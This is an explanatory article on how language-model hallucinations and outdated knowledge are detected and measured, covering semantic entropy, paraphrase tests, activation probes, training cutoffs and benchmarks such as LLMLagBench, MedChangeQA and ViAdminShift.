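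A score of 0.79 is useful for deciding which answers to check first, but a system that withheld every suspicious answer would also withhold many correct ones. The models in the study are now several generations old, and its results suggested that asking a model about its own answer works better in larger models, so the gap between the methods may have narrowed.

The software can group answers incorrectly. The researchers asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and others gave only the year. The software put the full dates and the years in separate groups and reported uncertainty, although the answers agreed and were correct.

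The more serious limitation is that a model can repeat the same wrong answer. Ten identical answers have an entropy of zero whether they are right or wrong. Invented answers can be consistent too, and some of the confident errors that Simhi and colleagues collected had low semantic entropy.

### Asking in ten different ways

A model may give the same wrong answer each time a question is repeated word for word, but answer correctly when the question is reworded. Kim and colleagues tested for this in October 2026 by asking Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions from two existing benchmarks. When a model's first answer was wrong, they checked its answers to reworded versions that added no hints, using different instructions and sampling settings. If any of these answers was correct, they concluded that the model could access the relevant knowledge.

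Below, "recoverable error" means what the paper calls a semantic illusion, which at least one version of the prompt corrects, and "persistent error" means what it calls a confabulation, which no version corrects. The distinction is useful because a developer may be able to fix a recoverable error by changing the prompt, while a persistent one probably requires new information.

The researchers tested 30 AI-generated paraphrases of each question but found that about ten were enough, because the labels from ten agreed closely with those from all 30 (Cohen's kappa was about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Trying more paraphrases can turn a persistent error into a recoverable one but never the reverse, so the measured share of persistent errors is an upper limit on how often the model cannot retrieve the knowledge.

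A single correct answer is weak evidence of knowledge, though, because the model may have guessed. Among the recoverable errors, the typical question got a correct answer in only about five of 30 paraphrases from Gemma and four of 30 from Llama. Suppose a model guesses afresh each time among ten equally plausible names, one of them right. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

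The chance of passing the test by guessing is under 3 percent for a birthday, which has 365 possible dates. The test is therefore more reliable for questions with many plausible answers. Requiring two or three correct answers would make it stricter.

The instructions strongly affected how many errors were persistent. When they asked only for an answer, 62 percent of wrong first answers were recoverable, 36 percent were persistent, and in 2 percent of cases the model expressed doubt. The researchers then added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The recoverable share rose only slightly, to 64 percent, but the persistent share fell to 4 percent and expressed doubt rose to 32 percent. So a model would express doubt at least once on most of the questions it kept getting wrong, if the instructions allowed it to.

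The test compares the model's answers with a known correct one, so a user can't use it to check whether a new answer is right. Kim and colleagues used it to find out which kinds of error existing methods can detect.

### Which errors do the detectors catch?

They re-evaluated 14 methods published between 2021 and 2025 for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using only the original wording of each question. The detectors flagged answers that expressed uncertainty more often than confident errors of either kind. The table shows the average share of wrong answers missed by the seven methods that rely on estimates of uncertainty.

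| Type of error | Missed, with instructions that ask only for an answer | Missed, with an added invitation to say "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | 35.6% | 35.9% |
| Persistent | 34.2% | 50.4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 22.9% | 30.8% |

A benchmark that counts hedged errors as hallucinations can make a detector look more useful than it is. A reply such as "I'm not sure, but it may be Doyle" already warns the reader. A detector can earn a good score by flagging replies like this while missing half of the errors that a model states with full confidence every time.

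Results varied widely between methods. For the persistent errors with the added invitation, the standard deviation across the seven methods was 33.5 percentage points, more than twice the gap between 50.4 and 35.9 percent. The labels also apply to questions rather than individual replies. A question counts as expressed uncertainty if the model never answers it correctly and voices doubt in at least one version, even if its first answer was confident. Some of the flags in that row may therefore have caught confident errors where the model would have admitted doubt under a different instruction.

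Methods that look for words of doubt were the best at detecting expressed uncertainty and the worst at detecting persistent errors, which contain no such words. Methods that compare repeated answers, as semantic entropy does, corrected more recoverable errors than any other uncertainty-based group. This fits the 2024 account of semantic entropy, which is designed to detect answers that change with the wording.

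Persistent errors were much harder to correct. The seven uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30 percent of the recoverable errors they detected but only 2 to 4 percent of the persistent ones. Methods that brought in outside information corrected about 20 percent of the persistent errors. This was still a smaller share than they corrected of the recoverable errors, perhaps because the added information was not always what the model lacked.

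### Reading the activations

If a confident error leaves no trace in the wording, it may still leave one inside the model. To build a probe for correctness, researchers ask a model many questions with known answers and record its activations as it replies. They label each reply right or wrong, then fit a small classifier that predicts the label from the activations. A common choice is logistic regression:

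probability that the answer is wrong = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations at a chosen point in the model, and the probe learns the weights w and the constant b during training. It can then score a new answer in a single pass, without drawing ten samples.

The probe in Farquhar and colleagues' comparison worked this way, using the activations at the end of the answer. It performed worse than semantic entropy even on questions like those it was trained on, and its performance fell further when the researchers tested it on a different set. The probe had apparently learned patterns specific to a type of question, which is a problem in real use because people ask questions of every type.

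Results from 2026 are more encouraging for persistent errors, which other methods miss. Among the uncertainty-based methods that Kim and colleagues tested, those that read a model's internal states detected these errors best. They also detected persistent errors better than recoverable ones, whether the labels came from one paraphrase or 30. However, only four of the methods read internal states, and not all four are simple probes. The researchers also tested them on just two models, both much smaller than the leading ones.

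What a probe detects depends on the labels in its training data. If the wrong answers in that data include invented names, outdated names and copied misconceptions, the probe learns whatever distinguishes that mixture from correct answers. It might still flag Doyle but miss a well-learned falsehood like Keller. Probes also require access to the model's activations, which users of commercial chatbots normally lack.

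### Checking long answers claim by claim

A long answer can mix true and false claims, so a single verdict on the whole text is not very informative. If each of 20 claims independently has a 5 percent chance of being false, 19 are true on average, but the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A grader that fails any answer containing an error would therefore fail most such answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest measuring degrees of hallucination instead, based on how many errors an answer contains.

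Farquhar and colleagues break the text into separate factual claims rather than resampling it whole, because a second biography may cover different events from the first without contradicting it. For each claim, a language model writes questions that the claim would answer. The original model answers each question three times, and the software computes the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. It then averages the entropy over the questions for that claim.

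For example, a biography of Brandt might say that Brandt studied in Leeds. The software asks the model where Brandt studied, and the model answers York, Leeds and Durham. Counting the original claim, there are two answers of Leeds and one each of York and Durham, which gives an entropy of 1.04 nats. Four answers of Leeds would give zero. The reader can then check the education claim before claims with more stable answers.

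The researchers tried this on biographies that GPT-4 had written of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They labelled 150 claims by hand as true or false. Semantic entropy distinguished true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. The sample is small, the model dates from 2023, and the method would still miss a false claim if GPT-4 repeated it every time.

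More recent tests of long documents compare the text with a source. Artificial Analysis tests AI agents on 120 legal tasks in its current version of a benchmark from the company Harvey. It checks each document they produce against the files supplied with the task. One material hallucination reduces the score for that task to zero, even if the work meets every other requirement. The firm also runs a medical benchmark in which three language models judge each answer. An answer passes only if a majority find that it is complete and that none of its claims contradicts the patient's records.

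Both checks can catch a claim that a model repeats every time, which semantic entropy can't. But they test for hallucination in the older sense of a statement that the source doesn't support, so a document that faithfully copies a mistake from the files will pass.

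## How does a fact that was true in training become a wrong answer?

In the simplest case, a fact changes after the knowledge cutoff and the model's weights are not updated. Osei replaced Brandt at the Northmoor Museum in March 2025, but the model with a cutoff of June 2024 still gave "Brandt" the same high probability, so its previously correct answer was now wrong.

Elbadry and colleagues define this kind of change by comparing two dates. Let a(f, t) be the correct answer to a question f at time t, and let τ be the model's cutoff. The fact has drifted if

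a(f, τ) ≠ a(f, today)

For example, when asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024, a Llama 2 model with an estimated training cutoff of September 2022 named Tom Wolf. Wolf was governor at the cutoff, but Josh Shapiro had replaced him by 2024.

More of a model's facts go out of date the longer it stays in use. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page still listed Claude Haiku 4.5 as a current model, though that model's knowledge was reliable only to February 2025, about a year and a half earlier. The effect extends beyond single facts. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that models handle text less well the further its date lies from that of their training data, and that the loss is greater for newer text than for older.

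### Why can a model be out of date before its cutoff?

Suppose a newer model has a cutoff of June 2025, three months after Osei's appointment. Its corpus would contain years of pages about Brandt and only a few weeks' worth about Osei. If 950 passages name Brandt and 50 name Osei, the arithmetic used for planted text gives "Brandt" a 95 percent probability. Real passages often contain dates, which help a model tell old statements from new ones, but the older name still appears in far more passages. The Llama 2 model also named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, although Tuchel had left the club before the model's cutoff.

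Web crawls add to the imbalance because they collect old copies of pages along with new ones. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed how far this can shift what a model learns. They collected a version of 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on every version. The month with the lowest perplexity, whose versions the model fits best, is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

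The RedPajama model's effective cutoff was in mid-2019, even though its developers had included a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. The researchers searched the training data and found that over 80 percent of its Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. Much of this text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. Software that removes duplicates had missed many of the extra copies, some of which differed only in spacing or citation numbers. The developers of another dataset, RefinedWeb, had excluded Wikipedia's own site, but copies of its articles on other sites still got in.

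Removing duplicates from the training data can also make a model's knowledge older. The Pile contains three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, and the knowledge of models trained on it closely matched Wikipedia as of that month. When one of these models was trained without the duplicates, its effective cutoff was earlier because older copies of Wikipedia pages from the web had more influence.

The problem depends on the source. For *New York Times* articles, which accumulate over time instead of replacing one another, the effective cutoffs of the models tested agreed with the stated ones. Perplexity measures only which version of a text a model predicts best, so a model with an effective cutoff of 2019 may still have learned many facts from 2022.

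Later models show the same lag. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* on five models from the OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families, all with a cutoff of December 2023. The Wikipedia versions that best matched the models were three to five years older than the cutoff.

A single cutoff date is therefore an incomplete guide to what a model knows. Anthropic publishes two dates for each model, one for the end of its training data and one up to which its knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Haiku 4.5, these are July 2025 and February 2025. One likely reason for such gaps is that people keep writing about an event for months or years, so training data contains relatively little about its final months. Some developers publish no date, and a model's answer about its own cutoff can be wrong. According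 to *LLMLagBench* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4's answer was April 2024, while Anthropic's date was January 2025.

A model can give outdated answers about even very prominent facts. Claude Opus 4.6 has a reliable cutoff of May 2025, four months after Donald Trump's second inauguration. Yet the standing instructions for Anthropic's chat apps, contained in its *System Prompts*, had to state that Trump was president. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, explains that the model would otherwise have denied it, partly because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, which has a reliable cutoff of January 2026.

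### When the model has learned both answers

A model that names a former office-holder may also have learned who the successor is. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, call this parametric temporal conflict. They used Wikidata, a public database, to collect 8,746 cases between 2010 and 2024 in which one person replaced another as head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson or head coach. They tested four base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

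Each model read a plain question ("Who is the head coach of this team?") and a dated one ("As of 2023, who was the head coach of this team?"). The researchers then scored the old and new names by their average log-probability per token:

s(name, question) = (1/n) Σ log p(token)

where n is the number of tokens in the name. A handover counts as a conflict if the old name scores higher after the plain question and the new name scores higher after the dated one. To exclude new names that a model had probably never learned, the researchers kept only handovers in which the new name scored at least −3 after the dated question. This corresponds to a typical probability of about 5 percent per token.

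Depending on the model, 28 to 66 percent of the handovers passed this filter, and 4.1 to 10.3 percent of those were conflicts. The old name scored higher in 53 to 54 percent of all handovers, and these conflicts account for only about 2 to 13 percent of those cases. In the rest, the new name failed the filter or the date did not reverse the order. Many of these models had probably not learned much about either person, since 53 percent is close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

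Putting a short date, such as "In 2023:", before the plain question restored the new name in 61 to 81 percent of the conflicts. The weights had not changed, so they must already have contained the new name. But the researchers had selected these cases because a dated question favoured the new name. The result therefore shows that a second, shorter wording usually works on these cases too, not that a date would correct 61 to 81 percent of all stale answers.

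The researchers also copied the activations at one layer from the dated question into the plain one. At the most effective layer, this switched the preferred name in 72 to 85 percent of cases. But all these tests compared two names that the researchers supplied. When the models wrote freely, they often gave no name, and no method consistently produced the new one.

Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, found a similar preference in the written answers of recent chat models. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. Of 67 models, at least 20 usually named the right province when the question mentioned the merger. But when simply asked which province an old address was in, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province at most 11 percent of the time. Adding "as of" and a date to the question raised this to as much as 100 percent.

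A question that names an abolished district could seem to be about the old map, so the researchers also used place names that were still valid after the reform. With these names, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 put the new province first in 85 to 93 percent of answers, so the wording may partly explain their earlier answers. A DeepSeek model still gave the old province for 82 percent of the names that had also existed before the reform.

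### What does "current" mean to a model?

A language model has no clock, so it can learn today's date only from its input. Anthropic's chat apps put the date at the start of every conversation, but developers who connect to the model directly have to supply it themselves.

When a prompt doesn't give the date, a model tends to place the present near the end of its training data. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this with phrases such as "In 2019 there", which a model might continue with "was" or "is". They defined the model's current year as the first year for which present and future verbs were more probable than past ones. Across 13 base models, this year differed from the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years.

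Telling a model the date only partly solves the problem, because the model can repeat the date without treating it as the present. When the researchers put a different year in the system prompt, instruction-trained models repeated that year in 94.6 percent of cases, but the year implied by their verbs shifted to match it in only 1.7 percent.

The same thing may happen with facts. Phan and Nguyen gave 12 models the current date in the system prompt, with step-by-step reasoning turned off, and ten still gave only the old province in 68 to 100 percent of answers. Putting an "as of" date in the question worked better, eliminating these answers in seven of eight models when the models reasoned first.

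Words such as "current" are less reliable than a date because their meaning depends on today's date, which the model may not have. In Hossain and colleagues' study, an instruction to give the current, most up-to-date fact restored the new name in only 15 to 42 percent of conflicts, far less often than a date did. But for three recent Claude models, adding the Vietnamese word for "currently" to a question worked about as well as adding a date.

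A model can't report a change that came after its training cutoff, however the question is worded. The training data of the model from June 2024 doesn't show Osei as the museum's director, so the model has no basis for naming Osei when a user asks who directs the museum "as of December 2026". At best, it can use the date to work out that its information is two and a half years old, and answer that Brandt was the director in mid-2024.

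### Facts age at different rates

The boiling point of water at sea level will not change after the cutoff, but the coach of a football club may change within months. Suppose the holder of a post changes on average once every T years, at random times. The chance that nobody has replaced the holder s years after the cutoff is

e^(−s/T)

Suppose a model learns in training who holds a post, and the post changes hands at random times. After 18 months, the chance that the model's answer is still correct is 47 percent if the post changes hands every two years on average, and 83 percent if it changes every eight. Posts with fixed terms are more predictable, since an answer about a president usually stays correct until the next inauguration.

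Medical guidance tends to change in steps. A health agency might recommend for 15 years that screening start at age 50, then lower the age to 45. "50" is right until the revision, but afterwards it will still appear in 15 years of leaflets and articles. Practical health information can also expire without warning. For example, Anthropic instructs Claude to direct people with eating disorders to a particular helpline because another well-known one has closed permanently.

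Software interfaces can change with every release. Anthropic lists three changes in Claude Fable 5.1 that can break programs written for Claude Fable 5. For example, a request that forces the model to use a tool now returns an error. Fable 5.1's training data end in June 2026, before its release in September, so even that model may write outdated code for its own interface. The old code still works with Fable 5, so the right answer depends on the version as well as the date.

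Many facts can also change at once. Vietnam's reform abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 local units with 3,321, so thousands of addresses went out of date on the same day.

### What can retraining and editing fix?

Retraining on newer text moves the cutoff forward and fixes many stale facts at once, without anyone having to list them first. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists four models with a cutoff of June 2026, including a replacement for Claude Haiku 4.5. A retrained model's knowledge also goes out of date as facts change after its new cutoff.

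Retraining also leaves the old text in the corpus. Phan and Nguyen tested 13 Claude releases. The four oldest lacked information about the reform. The nine newer ones had it, but seven of them still gave the new province alone in at most 10 percent of answers to plain questions. The other two, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, did so in about half. Developers can reduce the share of old text by removing old copies or repeating the latest version of a source, as the Pile's developers did with Wikipedia.

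Knowledge editing changes a small part of a model's weights to replace one answer with another. An engineer could use it to make "Osei" more probable than "Brandt" without retraining the whole model. But, as Elbadry and colleagues point out, someone first has to identify the outdated fact. The engineer also has to get the new answer from outside the model. This is easy for one museum but much harder for the enormous number of facts a model has learned. The model's activations can help to narrow the search. Elbadry and colleagues trained a probe to recognise facts that had changed since the cutoff, and its AUROC was 0.80 to 0.93 across six models. Hossain and colleagues used a probe for a different task, finding the questions on which a model prefers the old answer although it has also learned the new one. Its AUROC was only 0.47 to 0.66, close to guessing.

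An edit may also fail to reach related facts. A model edited to name Osei as director might still generate text in which Brandt runs the museum's board meetings. Van Adrichem and colleagues saw a similar failure when they edited the year models treat as current. Edits aimed at verb tense brought the implied year to within six years of the target, but hardly changed the year the models gave in their answers when asked.

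If the model already contains the new fact, adding it again doesn't help, because the problem is which answer the model ranks higher. Hossain and colleagues changed that ranking by editing the activations directly, but including a date in the question worked better on all four models. They also warn that editing activations could install a false belief without leaving a trace. An edit that replaces "Brandt" with "Osei" would work just as well with a false name such as "Keller".

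Developers can also correct individual facts in the system prompt. Willison (2026) quotes a notice in the instructions for Claude Opus 5 about Anthropic's suspension of access to two models in June 2026, after Opus 5's training data ended. Like an edit, such a notice covers only changes that someone has spotted and written down.

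## How is a model tested for stale knowledge?

A test for stale knowledge needs a dated history of the correct answers to each question, such as "Brandt until March 2025, Osei since" for the museum's director. The tester can then look up whether a wrong answer used to be right. If the answer key listed only Osei, the tester would mark both "Brandt" and "Doyle" wrong and couldn't tell which was stale. Van Adrichem and colleagues ran a small test of this kind, asking models about 18 recurring facts and sorting the replies into answers that were correct at the cutoff, answers that were correct only in earlier years, hallucinations and refusals.

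The tester also needs to know roughly when the model's knowledge ends, to tell whether the model could have learned about a change.

### Where does a model's knowledge end?

*LLMLagBench* estimates the date at which a model's knowledge ends, using 1,713 questions about news events between 2021 and 2025, roughly seven for each week. A language model drafted about 8,400 candidate questions from news reports, and the researchers kept those whose answers were hard to predict. They would accept a question about who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024, but not one about the date of a yearly holiday. They instruct the model being tested not to speculate and to write "I don't know" when it doesn't know the answer. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matches the reference answer.

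With the scores in date order, an algorithm looks for changepoints, dates at which the average shifts. It divides the timeline into segments so as to minimise

Σ C(segment) + β × (number of changepoints)

Here C measures how much the scores vary within a segment, and the penalty β stops the algorithm from adding a changepoint for every small fluctuation.

The result for xAI's Grok-4 matched the developer's stated cutoff of November 2024. The model averaged 1.67 on events up to the middle of that month. Its score then fell in two steps, and from January 2025 it declined to answer 77 percent of the questions. The score for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B dropped only once, in September 2023, ten months before the cutoff that the paper lists for it. After the drop, it declined to answer only 32 percent of the questions, so it was more likely than Grok-4 to answer without the facts.

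Some models have more than one changepoint. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. In *LLMLagBench*'s results, 13 models from nine companies have a changepoint in February 2023. The questions may have become harder that month, or the companies may have used a common source that supplied less text from then on. *LLMLagBench* suggests that an early drop may mark the end of a training phase, but nine companies are unlikely to have all ended one in the same month. The last changepoint is therefore a better guide to a model's cutoff than earlier ones.

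*FinCutBench* (2026) runs a similar test with financial questions and updates them over time. Its estimated cutoff for Claude Haiku 4.5 matches the date Anthropic gives for reliable knowledge, not the later date when the training data ends. For some models, it found no decline in accuracy over the period it covered.

A model's accuracy may also decline gradually, without a sharp drop. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, asked models about clinical guidelines published between 2008 and 2026. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines became more recent, with no sudden change at the cutoff. They suggest that this is because newer guidelines appear less often in training data.

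A stale answer is one that used to be correct, so a tester looking for one has to ask about facts that changed. Questions about recent events, such as the one about the New York shooting, test for missing knowledge instead. That question had no answer before the shooting, so a model can't give an outdated one.

### Medical conclusions that changed

Medicine is a convenient subject for testing stale knowledge because its experts publish dated revisions. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) used reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence and updates its summaries as new studies appear. A language model turned each review's aim into a question and its conclusion into a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information. The resulting dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions. The 512 questions on which a later review reached a different verdict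 form a smaller dataset, MedChangeQA. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence that long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children, but a 2019 review found that they may help.

The researchers checked all 512 changed verdicts by hand. They then asked eight models for a verdict on each question and scored the answers twice, once against the most recent outdated verdict and once against the latest verdict. The score is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three possible verdicts.

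| Model | F1, old verdicts | F1, latest verdicts | Difference | Answers matching the old verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | −3.0 | 39.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | −0.2 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | +7.4 | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | −4.8 | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | −1.7 | 40.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | +3.9 | 32.0% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | −2.8 | 37.3% |
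| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | −1.0 | 37.1% |

(The paper prints differences of +2.9 for OLMo and −1.5 for BioMistral, but its own F1 scores give the values above.)

Six of the eight models fitted the old verdicts better, but this is weak evidence of stale knowledge. Random guessing among three verdicts would match the old one a third of the time, and no model matched it much more than 40 percent of the time. Favouring one verdict also affects the result. "Not enough information" accounts for 237 of the old verdicts but only 160 of the latest ones, because later studies often settled the question. A model that always gave that answer would have a difference of −5.2, and one that always answered "supported" would have +4.8. Every model in the table except Llama falls within that range.

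Vladika and colleagues call the difference an imperfect proxy. They also read many of the models' explanations and report that references to outdated studies were the most common reason for a wrong verdict. This is more direct evidence than the difference, though they give no count.

Guan and colleagues avoid part of this problem by giving each question its own set of options. Each of their 721 questions offers the current recommendation, an outdated one, two plausible distractors that were never recommended, and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current option 70.7 percent of the time, the outdated one 15.1 percent and the two distractors together only 2.9 percent. If its wrong choices had been random, it would have chosen the distractors about twice as often as the outdated option. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B chose the outdated option 23.8 percent of the time and the distractors 16.1 percent,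 so more of its errors look like guesses. However, a language model wrote the distractors, and they may be less plausible than a real former recommendation, so even a model that has learned neither the current nor the outdated recommendation might favor the outdated one.

When asked what an older guideline had recommended, the models were only 25 to 54 percent as accurate as they were on the current version. A model that chooses the current option may therefore not know when the advice changed.

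Multiple-choice questions also hide answers that are only partly stale. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline revisions, giving them the old recommendation and text from the updated guideline each time. GPT-5 judged separately whether each written answer recognised the change and whether it incorporated the change in full. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0 percent of the revisions but fully incorporated only 77.9 percent. Common errors in the smallest Qwen model included leaving out a condition and getting the strength of the advice wrong. About 5.9 percent of its answers kept outdated content and 4.5 percent mixed old and new guidance. A grader with only the labels "current" and "stale" would have to give mixed answers one label or the other.

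### Why include facts that did not change?

A model that gives the wrong province for a Vietnamese address may have learned the provinces as they were before the 2025 reform, or it may know little about Vietnam. To tell these apart, Phan and Nguyen included places that the reform did not change. Most of their 7,995 questions fall into four groups, according to whether the reform changed a place's province, its ward (the smallest local unit), both or neither. For nearly every question whose answer changed, the dataset also stores the old answer.

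Seven small models that had not learned of the reform correctly answered 73 to 91 percent of the questions in which neither unit had changed. When both had changed, they answered at most 1 percent correctly, and 88 to 95 percent of their answers matched the old map. This contrast is strong evidence that the reform caused the errors. The high scores on unchanged units don't show that the models can recall Vietnamese geography, because a question about an unchanged ward already contains the right name and the model only has to repeat it. This control group is also small, with 43 wards.

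The control led to a different conclusion about a larger model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, which had knowledge of the reform. It answered only 40 percent of the unchanged questions correctly and 35 to 42 percent of the others. Since its accuracy was similarly low on all of them, the reform can't explain most of its errors.

Testing unchanged places as well as changed ones shows whether a remedy for stale knowledge causes new errors. Adding an "as of" date to the question led many models to give the new province, but it also led Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 to assign some unchanged wards to a neighbouring province. The two models' accuracy on unchanged wards fell by 18 to 21 percentage points.

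Mentioning the reform in the question can also mislead the tester. The model MiniMax-M3 never gave the new province without a hint, but gave it 43 percent of the time when the question mentioned the reform. A date alone hardly helped, so the model was probably guessing a likely partner for the merger. Phan and Nguyen therefore counted a model as knowing the reform only if it named the right province at least half the time when the question mentioned the reform. They caution that scores near that threshold may still include guesses.

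Some answers contain both the old fact and the new one. In 70 percent of cases, Claude Fable 5.1 gave the old province and then mentioned the change. Its accuracy was 2 percent under the strictest rule, which accepts an answer only if it names the new province and no other, although 86 percent of its answers mentioned the new province. A user would learn of the change from such an answer, but software that reads only the first name would record the old province.

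The researchers repeated 80 of the questions three times on four models. Two of the models got the same label every time on 80 to 100 percent of the questions. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which gives the new province about half the time, did so on only 56 percent. This is an exception to the expectation that a stale answer seldom changes when the question is repeated. A model that has learned both the old and new answers may switch between them if neither is clearly more likely.

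### Sorting answers by their dates

Elbadry and colleagues applied the dated design to facts about heads of government, head coaches, chairpersons and owners. They took 1,342 facts from Wikidata, with start and end dates for each recorded holder, and turned them into 3,511 questions about particular years between 2010 and 2026. They tested six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024, then looked for signs of staleness inside the models.

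A program matched each answer to the recorded holders and placed it in one of five main categories. The examples come from a Llama 2 model with a cutoff of September 2022.

| Category | Has the fact changed since the cutoff? | Answer given | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Carney as head of the Bank of England in 2014 |
| Anachronism | No | A holder who left before the cutoff | Toshiba, not Sharp, as owner of Dynabook in 2020 |
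| Stale-recall | Yes | A holder who left before the cutoff | Tuchel, not Luis Enrique, as coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Wolf, not Shapiro, as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody in the records | Bilić, not Jelavić, as coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026 |

The labels anachronism, stale-recall and obsolete-current all describe stale answers in the sense used here, because each applies to an answer naming someone who once held the post. For the model with a cutoff of June 2024, the answer "Brandt" would be obsolete-current, because Brandt still held the post then.

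All six models, when wrong about a changed fact, gave names that matched no record more often than names of former holders. Llama 2 gave 864 unmatched names and 355 former holders. A wrong answer about a changed fact is thus not necessarily stale. Some unmatched names may belong to real holders missing from Wikidata, so the number of invented names is probably lower than the unmatched count.

### Can a probe find facts that have changed?

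The researchers trained a drift probe to predict from a model's activations whether a fact had changed since the cutoff. It has the same form as the earlier probe for correctness, but its labels record whether the fact had changed. It uses the activations at the start of the model's answer, and a penalty in training pushes unhelpful weights to zero. The researchers put all the questions about a given fact into either the training set or the test set, because the probe could otherwise have memorised that a particular post had a new holder.

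The drift probe's AUROC on unfamiliar facts ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 across the six models. This is surprising because a model can't have learned about an event that happened after its training data ended. The researchers therefore checked several ways the probe could have succeeded without detecting anything about the model's knowledge.

Questions about changed facts mostly concern years after the cutoff, so a probe could do well by recognising late years in the questions. When the researchers included all years, the AUROC was 0.94 to 0.98. The lower figures above come from training and testing only on years after each model's cutoff, which removes most of this advantage. In a check on five models, deleting the time-related words from the questions lowered the average AUROC only from 0.919 to 0.881.

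The probe might also have been reacting to the names of former holders. To test this, the researchers compared stale-recall with anachronism. Both contain such names, but only stale-recall concerns a fact that has changed. In every model, the average score was positive for stale-recall and negative for anachronism.

Another test gave the same question to two models with different cutoffs. The researchers chose facts that had changed between the two cutoffs, so only the earlier model's knowledge was out of date. In each pair of models, the earlier one received the higher score with a probability of 0.975 to 0.998, even when the cutoffs were only three months apart. The wording can't explain this, because it was identical for both models. But the result may be too favourable. Some pairs involved as many as 985 questions, more than the fifth of the dataset set aside for testing, so they may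 include facts the probes were trained on. Each model also had its own probe, and the two probes may not use the same scale.

The strongest alternative to the drift probe was a baseline that needed no access to a model. It estimated how often each post changed hands before the cutoff, then applied the same arithmetic of random changes as in the earlier example of football coaches and other posts. The score was higher for posts that had changed hands more often and for questions about years further past the cutoff. In the 92 percent of cases where the record showed at least one change before the cutoff, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.709 and the drift probe had 0.905. In the remaining cases, the baseline can't rank the facts because the estimated rate is always zero. The probe had an AUROC of 0.777 on those.

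The probe therefore uses more than the average rate of change. It may still be detecting that a change was likely rather than that one occurred. Training text about a coach's poor results or a governor's final term gives a model useful clues about the next few years, and a constant rate doesn't include them. The probe also worked better for facts that appear often with dates in Dolma, a public training corpus. Its AUROC was 0.945 for the quarter of facts with the most dated mentions and 0.782 for the quarter with the fewest. The researchers used Dolma as a stand-in because they did not have the models' own training data.

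The signal carries over to other subjects, with some loss. The researchers extended the dataset to 18 relations, including titles, sports teams and corporate structure. The average AUROC was 0.821 when they trained the probe on 17 relations and tested it on the one left out, and 0.785 when they trained it only on the original four and tested it on the 14 new ones. Nearly all of these relations are facts with one recorded holder at a time. The same probe may not work on medical advice or software, or on models much larger than 9 billion parameters.

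### Why do tests of confidence miss changed facts?

The researchers tried eleven existing methods on the same task of finding changed facts. Some used token probabilities, some compared repeated answers, and others used probes for truth or uncertainty. Their average AUROCs were between 0.49 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of an answer varies between tries, scored 0.54. A model that has firmly learned a former coach's name may repeat it every time, just as it would repeat a correct name.

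The comparison puts these methods at a disadvantage. None of them was designed to find changed facts, as Elbadry and colleagues acknowledge. Also, by the paper's counts, none of the models answered even a quarter of the questions correctly. Because so many answers about unchanged facts were wrong too, even a perfect detector of wrong answers would have trouble picking out the changed facts.

A more direct test measures the model's confidence in its stale answers. The researchers flagged answers above the 80th percentile of entropy, the spread of the model's token probabilities. This missed 55 percent of the stale-recall answers. About 31 percent of those answers had lower entropy than the typical correct answer, so no reasonable threshold would catch them.

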